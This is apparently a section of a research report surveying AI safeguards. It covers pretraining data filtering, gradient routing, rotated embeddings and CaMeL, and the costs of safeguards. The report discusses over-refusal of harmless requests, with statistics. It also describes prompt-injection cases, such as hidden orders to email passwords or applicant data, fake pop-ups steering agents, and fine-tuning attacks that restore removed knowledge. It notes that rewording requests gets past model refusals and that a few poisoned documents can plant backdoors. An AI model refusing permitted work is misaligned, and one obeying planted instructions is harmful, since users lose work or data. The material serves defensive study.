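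All the models then received the same kind of safety training and refused nearly every harmful request in standard test sets. The differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
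| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | 8.4% |

Oddly, removing everything harmful (second row) made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen what it was supposed to refuse. A five-point rise is weak evidence for that explanation, because Chang and colleagues found that chance in pretraining can affect robustness a lot. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is much less likely to be due to chance.

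After the mathematics training, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests if the researchers had introduced the warning tags only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% if they had used the tags from the start. This is good evidence for building safety in early, at least in small models.

Software can also use the tags while the model writes. It estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each of several possible continuations and drops the half with the highest estimates. This step is optional for whoever runs the model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can generate text without it.

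Mathematics problems are also a milder test than deliberately training the model to be harmful. O'Brien and colleagues ran this harsher test on two of Maini's models, one pretrained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. After up to 1,218 training steps on harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. It was also considerably easier to attack with a prompt that contained examples of harmful answers.

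Adding good material to the pretraining data may be easier than removing bad material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing in artificial text about AI alignment improved models' later behaviour and added to the effect of ordinary safety training, with little change in general ability. The method needs no new design and no filtering of other data. But neither rewriting nor adding text removes the facts an attacker might want.

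### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The main experiment by O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested factual knowledge. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words from a list of technical terms. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. The second stage is a small classifier that identifies which of the remaining documents are about the dangerous topic. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Developers can also skip it and discard everything the word list catches, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents.

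The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on harmless biology related to weapons, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones scored 33.9% and 34.7%, about halfway between the unfiltered model's score and chance. On a version that did not show the options, which makes such shortcuts harder, the filtered models scored at about chance level.

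So the filter removed much of the knowledge from models that didn't have a lot of it to begin with. General knowledge outside biology did not noticeably decline.

The filtered models' advantage appeared when the researchers attacked the weights by training the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breakers, and they lasted more than ten times as many steps as earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models because it could not restore knowledge they had never learned.

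Training for 10,000 steps still takes little compute by an attacker's standards. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as much text as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the text is the main obstacle. The harmless research collection they used had 24,453 documents, and its makers spent over $200,000 creating it and the accompanying tests. Material for a real weapon would probably be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

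Filtering removes facts from a model's training, but the model can still use those facts if they are supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An attacker who finds a document can therefore get the model to work with it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this attacker could also read the document without the model, which limits how much the model adds. A beginner may still need help understanding it.

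Circuit breakers covered this gap because they disrupt answers on the topic wherever the facts come from. Models with both safeguards did better across the range of attacks than models with either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the documents.

The researchers tried to go further by having another model write false versions of the dangerous documents and training on those. They expected wrong beliefs to be harder to overcome than ignorance. The attempt failed, and the filtered models' scores went up on several of the tests, probably because even false text about biology made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right.

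The gap could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous material and let only vetted researchers connect the model to a library containing that material. Everyone else would get a model that could reveal less of it if a jailbreak succeeded.

### Why filtering suits some dangers better than others

Filtering protected O'Brien's models against further training but did little for Maini's, probably because the filters removed different kinds of material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can pick up rudeness from a handful of examples without needing special documents, and seeing bad behaviour in pretraining may even help it learn what to refuse.

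The comparison between the two projects can't prove this explanation, because they differed in model size, data and tests as well as in the kind of harm. But the explanation fits both results. If it is right, filtering should be weakest where a dangerous ability consists mostly of ordinary skills.

Filtering might also work less well on larger models. The models in these experiments are small, and O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the method would work on larger ones. A larger model might infer a missing fact from related facts that the filter let through. It may also need less leaked text to learn the fact. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text. If models learn dangerous facts in the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents will let through enough to teach those facts once the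 training set is large.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove cyberattack skills from a model hundreds of times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

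The company also trained a version without these cuts, which makes this an unusually useful case. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

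The cuts had some effect, as the released model failed twice as many tasks as the version without them. But even with the material meant to teach these skills removed, K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 percentage points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain without the cuts.

The simplest explanation is that most of the skill came from general ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, guess what is wrong, write a program, run it and fix its own mistakes, and Moonshot was deliberately training all of these skills. Small improvements in them can compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps and the model has to get every one right, an overall success rate of 33.3% corresponds to about 90% on each step, 81% to about 98%, and 90.5% to about 99%. A modest gain in reliability at ordinary programming could therefore produce a large increase in hacking success.

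Another possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro started from K3 and probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Moonshot's cuts would then have limited only what later training added. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before their models had learned anything. The Kimi result therefore doesn't show that filtering a model's data from the beginning would fail for hacking. Testing this would require pretraining a large model without the hacking material, then giving it the same training in general programming.

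I would expect part of the skill to return even then, because a developer can't remove the programming without ruining the product.

The same difficulty could affect designs that confine dangerous knowledge to separate parameters, since programmers need most of the same knowledge as hackers.

Refusals add little protection here. In an evaluation published by NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found that the original K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, well behind the most capable US models at the time, which completed 28.5.

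K3.1 Pro has closed much of that gap. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the UK Institute reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest network. The result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, which was only to avoid exceeding the hacking ability of the best existing models.

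Anthropic's filter on Claude Fable 5 removed most of that model's advantage on undisguised cybersecurity tasks, whereas Moonshot's cuts removed about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough. But Moonshot could not have relied on a filter once it published the weights.

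## Proposals and tests that change the model's design

Moonshot changed what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned but kept the usual kind of network. Some researchers think the network itself has to change, because training can't reliably teach a distinction that the design doesn't represent. Their clearest example is prompt injection.

### Marking instructions and data differently

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a web page the user wants summarised. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. But the model still has to infer from context which words are instructions, and it often gets this wrong.

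Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave every token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. Learning a second table from scratch would have doubled the size of the first and required huge amounts of text labelled by role. They calculated the second embedding from the first instead, by splitting its numbers into pairs and turning each pair through 90 degrees:

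$$(a,\ b) \;\rightarrow\; (-b,\ a)$$

If a token's embedding starts with (3, 1) in an instruction, it starts with (−1, 3) in data. Rotating any pair $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$ puts the two versions at right angles, because $a \times (-b) + b \times a = 0$, so the network can tell them apart from its first layer. The rotation also preserves the angles between data tokens, which probably helps the model still understand the text. The software around the model selects what to rotate based on where the text came from. Someone who controls a web page can imitate a marker, but nothing they write there will stop the software from rotating the page's text.

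The researchers made this change to six open models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they gave standard versions of the models the same training, with markers and a prompt explaining which part was data.

They then inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data of 9,160 test cases. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The average success rate of prompt injections hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the rate for a second set of injections fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

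A further experiment suggests that the rotation was responsible. When the researchers gave the injected words their instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often. An earlier design, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, did much less to stop attacks. It made instructions and data easy to tell apart in the first layer, but less so in later layers.

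The benefit varied widely between models. The success rate of the second set of injections fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for the Llama 2 model of the same size. The larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, improved more on this test, from 45.3% to 31.4%. But on injections hidden in computer code, the smaller Llama 2 improved slightly and the larger one got slightly worse. Because these results cover only two sizes of Llama 2 and differ by test, they don't establish a trend with model size.

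An average success rate of 28% is also far from the strict separation of commands and data in a conventional database. The rotation marks where each word came from, but the network still has to learn to act on that information. Zverev and colleagues tested base models, which had no safety training, in single exchanges instead of long conversations, so it is unclear how much protection the rotation would add to a commercial model already trained against prompt injection.

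The method also depends on the attacker's words arriving as data. If the user is the attacker, as in most jailbreaks, the harmful request is the instruction. The researchers also tested attacks in which a user tries to override a developer's instructions, with the user's text marked as data. The rotation reduced the attacks' success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and by little or nothing on two others.

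### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Other researchers have changed where in the network a model stores what it learns, to deal with dangerous documents that a training-data filter misses. With gradient routing, developers reserve a small group of parameters for a dangerous subject, steer what the model learns about it into those parameters, and then delete them.

Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to adjust that weight so that the model predicts the current example better. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments. In one version, the change to a weight $w$ after example $x$ is

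$$\Delta w = -\eta \; m_w(x)\; g_w(x)$$

Here $g_w(x)$ is the gradient, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $m_w(x)$ is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 otherwise. Setting every $m_w(x)$ to 1 gives ordinary training. For a text about viruses, the developer sets $m_w(x)$ to 1 only for the reserved weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Routing* that related knowledge tends to collect in the reserved part of the network even when nobody has labelled it. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one position in its internal signals. The model came to use the same position for "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". They call this effect absorption. Once part of the network has learned a subject, it handles related text too, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it.

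Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering. In a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but the model also became worse at other stories.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and gave less clear results. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to the reserved part of the model, then deleted that part. At first this damaged the model's predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of biology papers. Brief extra training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two examples. Compared with before the deletion, the model's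 perplexity was still about 20% higher on biology papers and about 3% higher on general text. This shows that the knowledge had partly separated, but an attacker could easily use more than two examples.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, improved the method and called it selective gradient masking. They divide the training data into three groups:

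1. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
2. Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
3. Text with no clear label trains the whole network in the usual way.

To see how much knowledge escapes, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

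$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

With a filter that misses the same text, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from all of it.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments suggest the opposite trend for filters, which may have to catch a larger share of bad documents as training sets grow. But the models in the leakage test were tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than bomb-making is from chemistry.

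The researchers tried a harder separation, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general skill, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general skill. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training set. A model trained on data with biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science filtered out needed the same amount, while a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million tokens.

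### Larger models with removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio and some at Anthropic, added small modules to each layer of a network. Each module specialised in one subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. An operator can switch on any combination of the four, so one training run produces 16 different models. For example, a hospital laboratory might get the virology module, while the general public gets no modules. A developer could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights.

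Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and expressed the results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. Ratios on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while ratios on the retained material stayed near 1. Models trained on filtered data showed the same pattern. They suggest that a small model's skill at any subject is mostly general skill with language, which no method can remove, whereas a larger model also learns facts specific to the subject.

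This is one of the few safeguards that worked better as parameters increased, although the evidence has gaps. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and one of the 5-billion-parameter results did not fit the trend. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but they attacked every model with the same half a million tokens, which was a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

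Routing wasn't always necessary either, since the researchers got similar results by training a model without the dangerous subjects and then training a small add-on for each one. Routing did better when an operator switched on several subjects at once. Its advantage was clearest when half of the training data had no labels. The ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with either filtering or add-ons, though a model at 0.60 still has a good deal of skill in those subjects.

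Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the long post-training that turns a base model into a product. That training could teach the main network to do what the deleted module did. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. Moonshot's experience with hacking and programming suggests this overlap will matter most for cyberattacks.

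### A secure design around an unchanged model

"Architecture" can also mean the arrangement of software around a model. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* uses the word mostly in this sense when it argues that designers must develop an agent's safety and capability together. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, which leaves the language model unchanged.

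CaMeL splits an agent's work between two copies of a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the system works like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: find the file, summarise it, send the summary to this person.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes every call to outside tools.
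3. When the program needs someone to read the notes, the interpreter passes them to a "quarantined" model, which can return text but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these labels against a written policy and allows or blocks the action.

If the notes contain a hidden order to email the company's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may well treat it as an instruction. But the model can only produce a strange summary, because the program has no step that sends passwords anywhere. The design guarantees that text from outside can't add an action to the plan, even if the models follow every hidden order, so nobody has to measure how often they resist.

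The safeguard is therefore part of the system's architecture but external to the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a company can use it without access to the model's internals. The strongest guarantee against prompt injection in this section comes from software outside the model, which counts against the claim that safety must be built into it. CaMeL follows the same principle as David C's advice to restrict what a system can do, whatever it has read. But it does not protect against harmful requests from users, because it treats their instructions as trustworthy.

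The guarantee also has gaps, because outside text can't add steps but can affect which of the planned steps the system takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model has to plan for everything that might appear, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. An attacker can put a fake cookie pop-up in an advertisement, so that the agent clicks on it as planned and lands on the attacker's website. Written policies help little here, because "click at this point on the screen" could mean almost anything.

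CaMeL also leaves a gap when agents give each other instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. A second summarised the details and included the summary in a message asking the third to notify a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers closed this gap by making agents send instructions and data through separate channels. On a larger set of tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels.

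### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The privileged model has to write its whole plan before seeing any of the material, which makes many tasks harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models can plan more easily under these restrictions.

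Small models perform much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. With no attack under way, the agents completed 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it, and CaMeL more than tripled their token use. The programs they wrote often didn't run. Still, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the unprotected agents.

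In the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, injections succeeded more often against larger unprotected models. This is further evidence against relying on model size for protection against them. Their design, CapLite, doesn't let the model write any security rules. Fixed code allows an action such as a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 attempts, and agents completed 28.1% of tasks while using fewer tokens than unprotected agents.

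CaMeL reduces task completion most when an agent can't know the steps in advance. For instance, a shopping site may ask the agent to log in first or to fetch a code from an email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks of this kind and tested CaMeL on them with four models. No attack succeeded, but the agents completed none of the tasks. Without CaMeL, GPT-4o completed 53.3%. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in the standard benchmark for prompt injection require an agent to change its plan partway through, so results on that benchmark overstate how practical CaMeL is for open-ended work.

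A plan with many branches recovers some of the lost performance. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan that covered each situation it could predict, and about half of each plan typically went unused. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on computer tasks, but they ran without the written policies that CaMeL normally adds.

CaMeL is the only design so far in this section that researchers have tried on leading models, which was possible because it requires no retraining. The largest model tested with rotated embeddings had 13 billion parameters, and the largest tested with removable modules had 5 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 200 times as many as the first model and 560 times as many as the second. These results justify a larger trial, but they don't show how either design would work in a leading model.

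### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to replace the language model as the centre of an AI system. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. A "world model" predicts what would happen after each possible action, a cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Developers train part of the cost module, but the part that contains the system's basic drives is "immutable". LeCun has since argued that developers should add guardrails in the same way. In simplified form, the planner solves

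$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

where $s_t$ is the situation the world model predicts after action $a_t$, $C$ is the cost and $G$ is a safety limit. For a robot, $G$ could be positive whenever its arm comes too close to a person. Safety training makes a bad answer less likely, whereas this planner rejects every plan that it predicts will cross the limit, however the user words the request.

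Researchers have built parts of this design. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters that learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before. The planner looked for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. This tested prediction and planning, but not whether safety limits hold when someone tries to get round them.

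The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the objectives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves this problem unsolved. Distance from a person is easy to calculate, but compliance with "don't help anyone make a weapon" is not, so a developer would probably have to train a model to recognise violations. That model would make mistakes, and a planner is good at finding them. If the model misjudges one plan in 10,000 and the planner compares a million plans, about 100 of them will have the wrong score. The planner will favour any dangerous plan that wrongly appears safe and scores well. Fixed objectives also give little protection once a developer has published the system, because anyone with a copy can edit the cost module.

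### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and colleagues propose a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI that would be "safe by design". As Ball and colleagues summarise the idea, it would explain the world through Bayesian inference without taking actions or pursuing goals. One part would propose theories to explain the evidence, and the other would answer questions by weighing what each theory predicts.

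Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the chance of harm from action $a$ given the evidence $D$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_i P(\text{harm} \mid a, T_i)\; P(T_i \mid D)$$

The sum runs over the theories $T_i$. Suppose the guard assigns 90% probability to a theory in which the action is harmless and 10% to one in which it does harm half the time. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so a guard with a 1% limit would block the action, while a system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it.

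The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working system. In June of that year, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Until someone publishes tests of a working version, there will be no evidence about how the system's safety would change with its size.

Ball and colleagues object to both of the proposal's uses for a guard. In one, a Scientist AI suggests experiments and a more powerful one checks that they are safe. Under their theorem about answers, even the stronger system could miss hidden harm, because it would give harmful and harmless answers the same estimated risk and have to block both or neither. They add that if Scientist AIs are trustworthy, it is unclear why one needs to check another.

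The other use is guarding an agent. Here Ball and colleagues apply their argument that a guard as capable as the system it oversees would make that system unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. This comes closest to a reply, but it addresses only the problem of guards that are too weak, not whether an equally capable guard makes the agent unnecessary.

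Bengio and colleagues' account of agency, which Ball and colleagues cite, suggests a reasonable answer to the duplication problem. It holds that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. A guard could be as intelligent as an agent but lack the other two, so it wouldn't replace an agent that books flights or runs a laboratory. Ball and colleagues reply in effect that judging harm may require agency, because carrying out an action is sometimes the only way to find out what it does. That is true of some actions, but a guard can refuse when unsure, and many dangerous requests can be recognised without an experiment.

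Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own. Building an AI without goals does less to prevent misuse by people, because a person who wants to make a poison already has the goal and needs only accurate answers, which a Scientist AI would be unusually good at giving. Its developers would still have to decide which questions it should answer and enforce that decision against people who disguise what they are asking.

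## What each kind of safeguard costs

After deciding what a model should refuse, a developer must choose where to enforce that decision. The choice affects how many harmless requests the product refuses, how much computation it needs, how well the model performs ordinary tasks, how quickly the developer can fix a flaw, and how much an outsider can verify.

### False refusals

Cunningham and colleagues report that successive versions of Anthropic's filters flagged 0.38% and 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At those rates, the filters would stop 38,000 and 5,000 of every 10 million ordinary exchanges, respectively.

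Nearly all of these flags would be mistakes, even if the filter never missed an attack, because so few users ask for anything dangerous. Assume, purely for illustration, that 100 of the 10 million exchanges were truly harmful and that the filter caught them all. The share of mistaken flags at the lower rate would be

$$\frac{5{,}000 - 100}{5{,}000} = 98\%$$

With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, it would still be 80%. A flag is therefore a reason to withhold an answer or look more closely, but it is poor evidence against the user. With 100 harmful exchanges, a company that banned everyone it flagged would ban users over 49 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

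Researchers usually measure a model's own false refusals on harmless requests written to sound harmful, so the rates are much higher than on ordinary traffic and the two aren't comparable. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
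|---|---|---|
| None added | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the training included harmless requests that look harmful. Including them more than halved the false refusals but lowered safety by about three percentage points.

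The wording of the training answers also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training a model on statements of refusal increased them, while training it only on the reasons for refusing produced the fewest, with comparable safety. The pattern held in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. One-sentence reasons worked about as well as longer ones, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the result.

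Size seems to matter less than the developer's choices. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models instructed to adopt a persona. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, the version with 32 billion parameters wrongly refused up to 17% of requests on one task. The Qwen2.5 version of the same size refused almost none.

A safer model does not have to refuse more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave instructions to a care robot, and on average they wrongly refused 11.9% of harmless requests. A model's rate of wrongful refusals was almost unrelated to how often it obeyed harmful requests (a correlation of −0.10). Among models from the same developer, though, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

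How much a false refusal hinders the user depends partly on whether it comes from the model or a classifier. When the model itself refuses, the user can often get an answer by asking for something slightly different. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Jordan counted blocks by the companies' classifiers separately, because nothing said earlier in a conversation can change them.

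### Computation and delay

A company pays for safety training once, but it pays to run a filter on every exchange. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples in about ten minutes on eight chips. Commercial safety training is surely much larger, but its cost doesn't grow with the number of users.

Some safety training adds a running cost. Sun and colleagues teach their models to write a safety assessment before answering any request, even a harmless one, and the operator pays for those extra words each time.

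External safeguards add anywhere from almost no computation to several times the amount needed for the original answer. Anthropic's latest filters add about 1%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven add-on defences on six small open models. A simple statistical check of the prompt added very little computation. The defences that added the most ran the model on several altered copies of each prompt.

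How much delay a filter adds depends on when it checks the answer. If it has to check the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the model has finished writing and the filter has finished checking. Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this wait by checking the answer in batches while the model writes it.

### Lost capability

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues measured this "safety tax" on s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They trained it further on one of two sets of safety examples, then tested it on mathematics and science.

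| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on reasoned responses | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model perform worse than it had before it learned to reason. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost about 15 points on the science test after the same training.

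The result probably overstates what a careful developer would lose. Each direct refusal came with a short, fixed passage of "thinking", so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. The training also included no ordinary problems to maintain its other skills. Reasoned examples did less damage, especially to a model related to the one that wrote them. That model lost only one point on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

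Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. Sun and colleagues work on the training steps instead. At each step they calculate the adjustment $g_s$ that would improve safety and the adjustment $g_r$ that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they replace the safety adjustment with

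$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−3, 4), the new adjustment is (0, 4), which drops the part that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. The researchers prove that this prevents direct harm to reasoning when the steps are small, but larger steps can still cause some harm.

Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, compared with 65.5% before safety training. The correction explains only part of why the loss was so small, since leaving it out lowered the score by 2.5 points on one mathematics test and 1.2 on one programming test. How much a model loses depends heavily on the training method. Five other methods lost between 2.0 and 5.6 points at this size, while the direct-refusal experiment lost 31.

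The same comparison gives some evidence on whether larger models pay less. It shows how the average score on the five tests changed after safety training at three sizes:

| Method | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

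The loss grew with each increase in model size for two of the methods, and the 7-billion-parameter model did worst with the others. Some of these differences are probably noise, because a single question on the shortest test moves the average by about 0.7 points.

Older results are more favorable to large models. One study that Canale reviews found that training on human feedback lowered general test scores in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised them at 13 billion and 52 billion. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found a harm that shrank with size in three open model families, but it measured the effect of general instruction training on one narrow property of stories. So larger models may lose less from post-training in general, but the losses from safety training in reasoning models show no steady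 trend with size up to 14 billion parameters.

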